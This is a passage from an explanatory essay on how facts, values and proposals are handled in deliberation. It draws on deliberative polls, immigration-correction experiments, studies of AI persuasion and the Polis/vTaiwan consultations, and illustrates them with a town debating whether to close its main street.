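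In the street example, the choice of counting rule can change which draft wins. Suppose three residents believe the rumour and two have seen the figures. The Schulze method still picks draft A, by three votes to two. Under a rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, draft B wins by seven points to six. Residents who think the machine simply discovered their common ground won't know that a different way of counting would have led them to look at the figures.

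It is less clear that people generally see AI as objective. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people who thought they were talking to an AI rated the conversation as less neutral than people who thought they were talking to a human. But among those who thought it was an AI, people who tended to see machines as objective found the conversation more neutral and changed their beliefs more. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. A town may therefore have some residents who trust the AI too much and others who stay away because of it.

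Satisfaction is a poor guide too. Participants in the charity experiment preferred having a facilitator and often said it included everyone, but Parisi and colleagues found that people's shares of the conversation were no more equal with one than without.

Tessler and colleagues propose explaining clearly how the system works and showing members how it predicted they would rank the drafts, so they can correct its mistakes. This would address part of Cohen and Kugelberg's concern, but the statement should also carry a notice that the facts are unchecked, since neither measure would make that clear.

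### Is agreement the right goal?

Political theorists have different complaints. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. Palomo Hernández adds that participants didn't set the agenda, because a language model wrote the questions they discussed and the designers removed unsuitable ones. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that the system could become a "consensus machine" that finds wording everyone accepts without dealing with the underlying conflict. The machine's approach may not fit Habermas's own views either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the critic Volpe that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus.

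The developers anticipated some of this. The 2024 article says that a group statement can include a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a remaining disagreement. The 2026 paper defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement could therefore read "we agree on X but disagree on Y", and the group could still reject it.

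This answers the theorists reasonably well, but it makes unchecked facts a bigger problem. According to the 2024 article, common ground gives a group shared information for later proposals. The accountant might let "shops will lose a third of their trade" pass to keep the conversation going. If the council then designs a compensation scheme around that figure, it will be relying on a claim that the accountant knew was wrong and the other four people in the group hadn't checked.

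### Can software say what kind of disagreement is left?

A mediator's report that a group disagrees on something is more useful if it also indicates whether evidence would help. No published study appears to have given groups a mediator that labels claims as factual or evaluative and measured the labels' effect, although some of the parts needed for this exist.

The closest system is probably *TruthSplit* (2026), which uses language models to compare different perspectives on an argument. It sorts their disagreements into conflicts between values and differences in definitions, assumptions, or priorities among shared values. It also traces each perspective from values to conclusion to show where they diverge. But the category for assumptions includes both empirical and normative ones, so a town couldn't rely on that category to identify what to investigate. "Traffic will move to Mill Lane"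 and "residents shouldn't have to put up with other people's traffic" could both be classed as assumptions.

Koçak and colleagues also looked for differences of definition, a useful addition to facts, values and actions, and found them unusually important in the debate about AI companions. On the main street, two residents might argue about whether closure would ruin the bakery because one of them thinks "closed" would apply to the 6 a.m. flour delivery. A mediator could resolve that by asking each of them what they mean by "closed".

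A mediator has to find claims before it can label them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) says that no robust method exists for extracting arguments from text, although language models are making new approaches possible. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) provides training data from French citizen consultations. Its annotators labelled passages within contributions, which suits those that combine several kinds of claim.

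Reports of how well models extract values vary widely. For *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in everyday dilemmas that people had posted online, and human checkers accepted 92% of 800 answers. By contrast, Singh (2026), in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, had two people independently mark the values, conflicts between values and points of agreement in several discussions. They found 18 of the same items in the first set of transcripts, while one found 14 that the other had missed and the other found 20. This gives an agreement score (F1) of

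$$\frac{2\times 18}{2\times 18+14+20}\approx 0.51$$

Much of the gap probably arises because approving a plausible answer is easier than finding the same one independently, and because the first study assumed that each option had one dominant value. If a mediator shows residents a list of their values and asks "Is this right?", many may therefore approve a list they would not have written themselves. The mediator should ask at least some of them for their values before showing them the list.

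Singh's bachelor's thesis used small models, but their mistakes are worth checking for in better models too. While Singh was refining the prompts, the model often found values with no basis in the transcript, treated one speaker's private hesitation as a conflict between values, and reported agreement on points only one speaker had endorsed. The last mistake would be the most serious in a town, because the council might stop asking about a question residents had never settled. The mediator can guard against it by listing, next to each point of agreement, the people who expressed it.

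## Do people choose differently once they have the facts?

Telling a town that its residents disagree about lost trade is useful only if knowing the facts would change what some of them want. If the four residents who believed the rumour would be just as wary of closure without it, the accountant's figures would make the group's statement more accurate but wouldn't change the decision.

The experiments on this seem to conflict. People who spend a weekend learning about an issue and discussing it often change their policy views, while those who read a single correction usually accept it but keep the same policy views.

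### A weekend on crime

A *deliberative poll* measures what a random sample of the public thinks about an issue before and after its members have had a chance to study it. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, describe the first one, which brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. It worked like this:

1. Researchers drew a random sample of British voters and interviewed 869 of them.
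2. Each person filled in a questionnaire about crime policy and answered factual questions, such as whether Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe. The interviewer then invited them to the weekend.
3. Those who accepted received a booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each.
4. In Manchester, they spent five and a half hours talking in twenty small groups, with trained moderators and randomly assigned members.
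5. They put questions from their groups to panels of experts for three hours, and to politicians from the three main parties for two.
6. They filled in the same policy questionnaire again.

Nobody had to agree on anything, and the researchers compared only the private answers.

Facts enter at several of these steps, and different people are responsible for them.

| Step | Factual content | Who checks it | Value judgment involved |
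|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Questions with right answers | The researchers | Which facts an informed person should know |
| Briefing | Claims in the arguments for and against | Experts and advisers with opposing views | Which proposals and harms get space, and what counts as balance |
| Small groups | Whatever members say | Other members, or the experts if the group asks them | Whose experience the group takes seriously |
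| Expert panels | Answers to the groups' questions | Rival experts on the panel | Which disagreements the panel represents |

*The Independent*, a newspaper that co-sponsored the 1994 poll, drafted the briefing and supplied the moderators. Later polls have used an advisory committee whose members hold different views. This protects against obvious bias, but opponents can overlook the same thing. If a shopkeeper and a cyclist vetted a briefing on the main street, they might argue over every figure on trade and both forget Mill Lane.

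Questions meant to be factual can also contain value judgments. Luskin and colleagues included three "empirical premises", which they regarded as matters of "is" rather than "ought". One was that prison hardens criminals, which evidence could settle. Another was about whether prison life was too soft or too tough, which evidence about prison conditions can't settle alone.

### How much did learning matter?

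After the weekend, the average answer had changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, while support for the death penalty stayed at about 3.8. The share of people who knew about Britain's prison population rose from 50% to 80%. Their average score on seven factual questions rose from 52% to 62%, and all of the improvement came from questions about the law rather than politics in general.

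Other polls have produced similar changes. Across nine national deliberative polls, 72% of 58 measures of policy opinion changed significantly, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*. In an Australian poll on becoming a republic, gains in knowledge appeared to drive the change in opinion.

To test this for the Manchester poll, Luskin and colleagues combined most of the policy questions into five indices, each running from 0 to 1. They then fitted this equation to each index:

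$$v_2-v_1=\alpha+\beta k+\gamma(v_1-g)$$

Here *v₁* and *v₂* are a person's views before and after the weekend, *k* is the share of the seven factual questions they answered correctly at the end, and *g* is the average starting view of the others in their group. If learning causes the change, *β* should have the same sign as the average shift. If people move towards their group's views, *γ* should be negative.

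On punishment, the average view moved 0.059 towards leniency and *β* was −0.075. For someone who started at their group's average, the equation predicts a shift of 0.013 if they answered no questions correctly and 0.088 if they answered seven correctly. Better-informed people also moved further in the direction of the average shift on policing, suspects' rights and self-protection. The exception was support for measures such as firmer school discipline and less violence on television, which rose overall but did not rise more among people who knew more.

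*k* measures what people knew at the end, not what they had learned, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that learning changed their minds. Luskin and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, because somebody who arrives knowing all seven answers can't show any gain, and they argue that such people often learn the most. That may be true, but well-informed people may also be better at following an argument or more willing to reconsider.

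The average score rose by 0.097. As a rough estimate from the equation, that gain accounts for only 0.097 × 0.075, or about 0.007, of the 0.059 shift on punishment, which is about an eighth. The real share is probably larger, because seven questions can't capture everything people learned in a weekend, but we can't tell from these data how much larger.

The poll also couldn't show whether people's values had changed, because the researchers expected little change and asked about values only in the first interview. Yet experts who defended suspects' rights asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused, which could make a wrongful conviction seem worse without adding any facts about the courts. Afterwards, participants were more willing to risk letting a guilty person go free than to risk convicting an innocent one. Better information about prisons doesn't obviously explain this judgment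 about inductive risk.

### Would they have changed their minds anyway?

The Manchester poll had no control group. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues included one in "America in One Room", a poll they held in Dallas in September 2019 and describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). They recruited 526 registered voters to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The control group was 844 people who answered essentially the same questionnaires but didn't attend or see the briefing.

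On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans started far apart. At least 15% of each party took the most extreme position, at opposite ends of the scale, and most party members who took a position leaned toward their own party's end. The researchers report that the deliberators' policy views became much less polarised. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the deliberators and the control group again about a year later and found significant differences in how the two groups intended to vote.

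The facts alone may not explain these changes. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues say that when earlier polls tested the components separately, people who received only the information showed little or no change of opinion. One possible reason is that people rarely think hard about a booklet until they have to discuss it with somebody who disagrees. Another is that a balanced booklet gives readers on both sides material to support their existing views. In either case, a mediator that only sends residents a fact sheet is unlikely to get the results of a deliberative poll.

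A mediator could also run the discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed three online polls from 2021 to 2023 in which software moderated the small groups. The software displayed a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and let the group vote to move on. Members then wrote and ranked questions for a panel of experts, as in the face-to-face version.

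Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether deliberation changed who agreed with whom. They used Kendall's τ to compare participants' order, from most opposed to most in favour, before and after deliberation. τ equals 1 if every pair of participants keeps its order, and the share of pairs that do is (1 + τ)/2.

| Poll | People who deliberated | Controls | Pairs in the same order after deliberating | Pairs in the same order among controls |
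|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, on the metaverse | 6,342 | 6,101 | 62% | 65% |
| 2023, on generative AI | 1,529 | 1,094 | 66% | 69% |

These figures are calculated from the median τ across the questions in each poll. On nearly every question, deliberation reordered people slightly more than was seen in the control group. About a third of the pairs changed places even among the controls, who had only answered the same questions twice.

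This makes some of the Manchester results less impressive. About 42% of participants gave a different answer on the death penalty after the weekend, but many of them might have done so even if they had not attended. The shifts in the average are harder to explain this way, because random changes should mostly cancel out.

Goyal and colleagues used language models to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions in the 2021 poll, which had 617 participants at American colleges. Groups tended to move towards a proposal when more of the talk supported it, and this link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes. Whether they introduced new ideas made no detectable difference. These are correlations, but a town should still be a little wary of examples and anecdotes, because a vivid story about a cousin's shop could influence a group more than it should.

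### Correcting one fact at a time

Correction experiments are easier to interpret than a weekend-long event because they isolate a single fact. Americans, for example, overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one study, the average guess was 28% of the population, when the true figure was 12%. People who guess higher also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect correcting the guess to soften their views.

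Learning the correct facts mostly did not change people's views on immigration in seven survey experiments run over 11 years and reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019). The experiments compared randomly chosen people who were told immigrants' actual share of the population with people who were not. John Sides writes on the political science site Good Authority that, in one experiment, estimates of that share fell by six points among people who read the correct figure and by 11 among those who guessed before reading it. Their policy views did not shift in any consistent direction.

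Hopkins and colleagues' 2016 working version gives the details of four of the experiments. Responses ran from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In one early experiment, a correction made people 0.24 points more restrictive, and in another, information made them 0.29 points less restrictive. The researchers then ran two larger experiments in 2010, with 957 and 906 people. Across these two, the estimated effect of reading the figure was 0.10 points in the restrictive direction, with a standard error of 0.07. That is consistent with no effect, and it suggests that any softening of views was small. People who had overestimated the most responded no differently from the rest.

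Fact-checks of politicians show a similar pattern. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*). In one, people read a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, and some versions included FBI figures showing a long-term fall. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even when the article also quoted his campaign chairman disputing the figures. The correction had no measurable effect on what they thought of Trump.

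Nyhan and colleagues measured support for a candidate, so their study is weaker evidence about policy than the immigration experiments. Someone can learn that crime has fallen and still support Trump for his positions on taxes or judges.

A correction may not even change closely related factual beliefs. Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, debunked specific claims of fraud in Arizona's 2022 governor's race and found no effect on people's broader beliefs about election integrity. Similarly, the residents might accept that the neighbouring town's shops recovered and still expect their own to suffer.

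### Why a choice can survive a correction

Suppose a resident opposes closing the street and says it would cost the shops a third of their trade. The accountant shows her the figures, she accepts them, and she still opposes closing it. Her continued opposition has at least three possible explanations.

Her values may explain her choice. She now thinks trade will probably recover, but she cares so much about the shops that, like the carer in the earlier arithmetic, she would need to be surer before switching. She has responded sensibly to the evidence, but a survey that records only her choice would not show that her belief about trade had changed.

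Or she may have decided first and found the reason later. Perhaps she distrusts the council and the rumour gave her a respectable way to say no, in which case she will find another reason once the rumour is gone. Hopkins and colleagues favour a similar explanation for exaggerated guesses about immigration, suggesting that they may be a result of hostility rather than its cause. People can also accept a fact but interpret it differently. Nyhan and colleagues give the example of a conservative who accepts that crime has fallen and credits tougher policing.

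Finally, trade may never have been decisive. Perhaps she mentioned it because everybody was talking about it, but she really minds losing the parking space outside her mother's flat. Immigrants' share of the population may likewise not be what decides people's views on immigration. Learning that it is 12% instead of 28% doesn't tell anybody whether immigrants take jobs, learn English or pay taxes. Sides points to another study in which a broader set of facts, including how immigrants fare economically and whether they learn the language, did increase support for immigration.

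That study makes it hard to conclude that people's views on immigration are unaffected by facts. It fits better with the idea that, at least for some people, the size of the immigrant population was the wrong fact to correct. But the experiments can't show how many people each explanation applies to, because all three predict that people will change their belief without changing their choice.

### Do chatbots change minds the way deliberation does?

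A town that can't afford a deliberative poll might ask residents to discuss the issue with a language model instead. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether these discussions move people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll.

They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. They recruited 4,088 Americans, assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and asked them to rate the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

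Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the conversations with the models. This held for political questions and questions about AI, but not among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

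However, the conversations with models didn't bring people's views closer together. On the political questions, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but it was essentially unchanged after these conversations. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

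Comparing the direction of the changes treats the deliberative polls as a standard of good influence. This requires that people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion, which Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call "one reasonable assumption" in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* The Manchester data support this assumption only in part. The comparison also requires that a different random sample, meeting on a different weekend, would have changed its views in much the same way.

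Even if the standard is sound, a model could move people in the same direction for worse reasons. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use faulty arguments or present only one side, and they recommend testing separately whether people's beliefs end up true. They also don't want developers to train models to match the polls. A match would not prove that a model's influence was good, but they would see a reason to investigate if there were no match or if people moved in the opposite direction.

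Another gap in the comparison is that it records only how much people favour a proposal, which doesn't show whether their factual beliefs or their values changed. A resident who drops her opposition to closure after talking to a model may have learned something about trade, or the model may have convinced her that trade matters less than she thought.

### Facts persuade, including false ones

Experiments in which a model argues for one side suggest that factual claims matter a great deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it a strategy. They measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these people and a control group.

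Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

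The apparent contradiction with the immigration experiments may be due to differences in method. Hopkins and colleagues chose one fact that they hoped was relevant, whereas a model that can make twenty claims and respond to the person's replies is much more likely to find one that matters to them. The experiments also measured different things. The amount of evidence might have impressed people who talked to a model, even if they didn't remember or believe any particular claim.

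The checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was nearly 13 percentage points lower.

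Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one false claim per conversation in the average condition and between six and seven in the most persuasive one.

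The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. The inaccuracies more likely arose because a model trying to produce two dozen supporting facts runs out of true ones. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But a more accurate model could still mislead people by presenting only the true facts that support its side.

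Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found much the same in real political contests. Models had large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. The experiments also covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, where models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear how well the results carry over to a real campaign.

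For a mediator, this means a change of mind is poor evidence of learning, since people can be persuaded without learning the facts. If residents switch to supporting closing the street after talking to the town's chatbot, the council should check whether they can answer factual questions about trade correctly and give the best argument for keeping the street open.

### Ask before settling the fact

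A mediator can find out whether a disputed fact matters before anyone investigates it, by asking each resident two questions. The first is whether they would close the street if the shops' takings recovered within three months. The second is whether they would still close it if the shops lost a third of their trade for good.

| If trade recovers | If the loss is permanent | What the mediator learns |
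|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Evidence about trade won't change this resident's choice |
| Keep open | Keep open | Nor this one's, so ask what would |
| Close | Keep open | The choice depends on the fact |
| Keep open | Close | Check for a misunderstanding, although the neighbour who wants an empty street might mean it |

The totals show whether an investigation could change the decision. Suppose 35 residents in 100 would close the street whether or not trade recovers, 40 would keep it open either way, and 25 would close it only if trade recovers. Closure then wins 60 to 40 if trade recovers and loses 65 to 35 if it doesn't, so the investigation is well worth paying for. If 55 would keep the street open either way, no finding about trade can produce a majority for closure, though the town might still want the figures to work out compensation.

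The two questions treat the outcome as certain, but real evidence will only make one outcome more likely. The mediator should therefore ask residents in the third row how sure they would need to be that trade would recover. If most say 90% and the best available study could support at most 70%, the town will know in advance that the study is unlikely to change the vote.

People may not predict well how they would react to the evidence. Some will say they would follow it because that sounds reasonable, and others will say they wouldn't because they don't want to help the other side. So the mediator should ask again after the findings come in. If a resident who said she would switch doesn't, she may not believe the figures or may have found a new reason for her position, and the mediator can ask which. Asking only a random half of the residents the hypothetical questions would also show whether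 answering them changes how people respond to the evidence.

No one can ask residents about every fact. Five disputed facts with two possible answers each make 32 combinations, and some residents' choices will depend on a particular combination. A baker might accept closing the main street only if trade recovers and the flour van can still get through at six in the morning. The town should probably ask about the two or three facts that residents mention most, then ask everybody what else they would need to learn before changing their minds. A resident whose mother lives on the main street can then bring up parking there before the town pays for a study of shop takings.

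## How do Polis and vTaiwan treat facts, feelings and proposals?

Polis is open-source software that lets anyone in a consultation add a short statement for everybody else to vote on. The resident whose mother lives on the main street could use it to bring up parking without waiting for anyone to ask. The software doesn't distinguish between facts, feelings and solutions. Taiwan's government and volunteer programmers have used it since 2015 in vTaiwan, a consultation process that aims to establish the facts before people discuss feelings or solutions.

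### How Polis turns votes into a map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method they built:

1. An organiser writes a prompt and a few opening statements, called seeds.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own.
3. The software records the votes in a table, the *vote matrix*, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement is 1, a disagreement −1 and a pass 0. If somebody hasn't seen a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it. It drops people who cast fewer than seven votes.
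4. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places everyone on a flat map.
5. A clustering method called k-means sorts people who are close together on the map into between two and five opinion groups.
6. The software estimates how likely each group is to agree with each statement, and multiplies these estimates to get a consensus score.

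In symbols, the estimate for group *g* and statement *c*, and the score for the statement, are

$$P_a(g,c)=\frac{1+N_a(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}\qquad\qquad C(c)=\prod_{g}P_a(g,c)$$

where *Nₐ* is the number of people in the group who agreed and *N* is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate at one half until votes arrive. (Polis uses the same formula for disagreeing and passing, so with no votes the three probabilities add up to 1.5. After 98 votes they add up to 1.01, so this hardly matters in practice.)

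Suppose Polis has sorted the town into 98 people who want to close the main street and 48 who want it open, and they all vote on two statements. The first is the false rumour from earlier, and the second is the traffic counter's reading, which many opponents of closure think is inflated.

| Statement | Closure group | Open group | Agreement among all voters | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
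| "The next town lost a third of its shop trade for good." | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.7 | 44 agree: 45/50 = 0.9 | 77% | 0.63 |
| "Nine thousand cars a day use that street." | 89 agree: 90/100 = 0.9 | 9 agree: 10/50 = 0.2 | 67% | 0.18 |

The rumour scores as common ground, while the true statement scores as a division, even though two-thirds of the voters accept it. Multiplying across groups is a form of *bridging*, which ranks content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. Community Notes also does this. Bridging protects a small group from being outvoted, even when that group is wrong about a number.

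Polis also selects the statements that best represent each group, partly by dividing the group's estimated agreement by everyone else's. For the traffic count, the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The town's report could therefore list a machine's reading among the opinions that define the people who want closure.

The scores would be the same if the statements had been "I miss the old market" and "Close it from May to September" and had drawn the same votes. Small and colleagues call their algorithms "agnostic to language and even content", which is why Polis worked in Chinese without any changes. But agreement can mean believing a factual claim, sharing a feeling or wanting a proposal, and a council that sees only the score can't tell which.

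Passes cause a further problem with factual claims. If 19 people in a group agree with a statement and 79 disagree, the estimate is 20/100, or 0.2. If 19 agree and the other 79 pass because they don't know, the estimate is also 0.2. In the first case, the council should find out why people don't believe the figures, and in the second it should publish them.

In a 2018 interview, Tseng and Tang discuss a stricter version of the score. Audrey Tang, who helped build vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, explained that it counts a group's support as zero unless more than half the group agrees:

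$$C(c)=\prod_{g}2\max\big(P_a(g,c)-0.5,\;0\big)$$

(The transcript has "min" instead of "max", which would contradict Tang's explanation.) The rumour then scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the traffic count scores zero.

Polis does help people answer one kind of factual question, what the other side thinks. People in Taiwan had argued for years about whether to allow online alcohol sales. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" once the two sides saw each other's ideas, because each was largely willing to give the other what it wanted. Mazur's power-line experts also spent years arguing against a view their opponent didn't hold.

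### Facts first, then feelings

vTaiwan began after students occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014 to protest against a trade deal with China. Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, describes how a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to an event run by g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, and asked them to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy.

Its facilitators used the Focused Conversation Method, which Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) divides into four stages, in which people share facts, then feelings, then opinions and values, and finally make decisions. This is close to a three-way split, with an extra stage for feelings. Tang says that stage is there because people need to vent before they can think about solutions. The baker who said that closure "would finish me" could say so at that stage without first having to produce accounts.

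The consultation on Uber, which began in 2015, roughly followed the four stages. Uber's UberX service let people without professional licences carry passengers in their own cars, and taxi drivers were angry.

| Stage | In the Uber consultation |
|---|---|
| Facts | Organisers linked to a folder of reference material that anyone could add to. |
| Feelings | People wrote statements and voted on them in Polis. |
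| Opinions and values | Officials, companies, drivers and scholars discussed the results in public meetings. |
| Decisions | The government pledged to adopt four points. |

Much of the factual material in vTaiwan came from the government. In an interview quoted by Barry, Tsai said she posted all her background material online so that the public could "see the same data as I do". Staff at a government-affiliated law institute rewrote proposals in plain language, and ministries had to answer questions within seven days. These are good ways to share information, but they don't give anyone the job of settling disputed facts. If a taxi company and Uber had submitted conflicting accident figures, vTaiwan could have posted both without deciding which were right.

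Facts also came up after the first stage, in the Polis vote. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderation left 98 statements, and the software kept the 1,238 people who had cast enough votes. These people formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. The statements included facts, feelings, values and proposals. Facts and proposals appeared both among the points of agreement and among the points that divided people.

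| Statement, shortened | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UberX drivers should have liability insurance. | Proposal | Broad agreement |
| Safety is the top priority. | Value | Broad agreement |
| The sharing economy can reduce waste. | Factual claim | Broad agreement |
| Uber drivers drive more safely than taxi drivers. | Factual claim | Typical of the pro-Uber group |
| It feels risky to ride in an UberX. | Feeling | Typical of the anti-Uber group |
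| Shut UberX down immediately. | Proposal | Typical of the anti-Uber group |

Small and colleagues list the fifteen statements with the most agreement, about five of which are mainly factual claims. One is that an app with tracking makes drivers less likely to take deliberate detours. That is plausible, but the vote shows only that most people on both sides believed it.

The two groups never agreed on who drove more safely, but both wanted passengers insured, so the government could require insurance without settling the question. A disputed fact matters much less when both sides want the same thing whichever of them is right. Similarly, in Denver, one bullet was better than the old one whatever weights people preferred.

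Vague wording also made some of the agreement easier. Both groups supported "fair regulation", but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. "Fair" is a thick term, and each side could apply its own standard. Such statements will tend to get higher consensus scores than ones that specify the exact rule.

### What became law?

According to Barry, the government pledged to ratify four points. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow. High-end taxis that worked through an app could operate freely if they didn't undercut existing metered fares. Apps would have to show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and the customer rating. And companies would have to report each ride to the Ministry of Finance for tax purposes.

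None of the fifteen most popular statements mentions paint or meters, so both points presumably came from the later meetings. The rule about meters involves a large value judgment because it protects taxi drivers' incomes at the expense of cheap fares, which were one of the things that distinguished the pro-Uber group. Polis helped set the agenda, but a smaller group seems to have made this trade-off at those meetings.

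The rules took years to settle. Miller reports in *Crossing Divides*, a 2019 BBC article, that new regulation let Uber operate with licensed drivers and let ordinary taxis use apps. In May 2019, Uber said it was "extremely disappointed" after the transport ministry passed a regulation known as 103-1. Tang later described the outcome more positively, saying that Uber had become a registered taxi fleet that never undercut metered fares, and that taxis could be any colour and raise their prices when demand was high.

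Tsai had offered g0v a binding consultation, and Barry describes a rule that the government must either act on each point of consensus or explain why it can't yet. This was a minister's promise, not a law. In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that the government didn't have to heed the results and that vTaiwan had dealt with only a couple of dozen bills. Participedia says that the government has carried out more than 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. But a topic can't go forward without government support, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens when the public wants something the government doesn't.

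People also choose whether to take part, so according to Participedia, participants may be better off than the average Taiwanese. Turnout can be low too. In a vTaiwan consultation in December 2024, described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop. The workshop measured how much people's opinions changed, which wouldn't show whether they had learned a fact or changed their priorities.

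Whether a disputed fact gets discussed after the vote depends on the facilitator. At a final meeting about electric vehicles that Miller watched, the only issues up for discussion were ones that most people already agreed on. If the town discussed only statements with a high consensus score, its meeting would cover the false rumour about shop trade but not the traffic count. Tang, however, recalled also presenting the statements that distinguished each group, including good points from a group with only 10% of the participants. That gives somebody at the meeting a chance to say that a traffic counter could settle the matter.

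### Who writes the statements?

The prompt for the Uber vote is still available in Chinese on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* page. It describes online ride-hailing as an innovative service and UberX as offering different choices and experiences, then ends with the question of whether UberX needs to obey the same laws as taxis and car rental companies. A taxi driver might have preferred to ask whether a company should be allowed to carry passengers without a licence, which would shift the burden of proof to the company.

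The prompt also includes an instruction to begin each statement with 我覺得 ("I feel" or "I think"). This probably makes the discussion more polite, but it also makes factual claims harder to tell from feelings, because "I think Uber drivers drive more safely" sounds like a personal feeling that others aren't entitled to correct.

Organisers can ask about values before facts. Tang and Curtis (2025) discuss a consultation on AI governance. Tang thought the subject was too vague for organisers to learn much by asking people how they felt about it, so the organisers first asked people to describe the future they would like in 2040, and then asked what stood in its way. Most people settled on online fraud and deepfakes. This order helps people decide which facts are worth investigating, although asking about obstacles may steer them towards threats.

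Tang aimed for nine seed statements in the Uber vote. Three were about the voter, such as "I have used Uber", three were positions, such as "I think taxation is important", and three were wishes for what the government should do. This is nearly a split into facts, feelings and proposals, except that the factual statements concerned the voters and not the effects of Uber. Tang took the positions and wishes from stakeholders and lobbyists. Only one of the nine statements, on accident insurance, ended up on the consensus list, so participants had clearly not just approved what the organisers gave them.

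Still, seeds affect what people feel free to write. In *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, the facilitator nodescription compares them to chalk lines on a playing field. If all the seeds about the main street are proposals, residents will probably write proposals.

Moderators then decide which of the participants' statements go to a vote. Tang did this alone for Uber, approving each statement before it appeared and mostly rejecting duplicates. But deciding what counts as a duplicate can erase the difference between a fact and a proposal. For example, the *Moderation* page of the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, advises moderators who have accepted "We need better traffic management" to reject "Traffic management has been really bad". The first is a proposal and the second is a judgment about the past. Someone could agree with the second but oppose the first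 because they would rather spend the money on a library.

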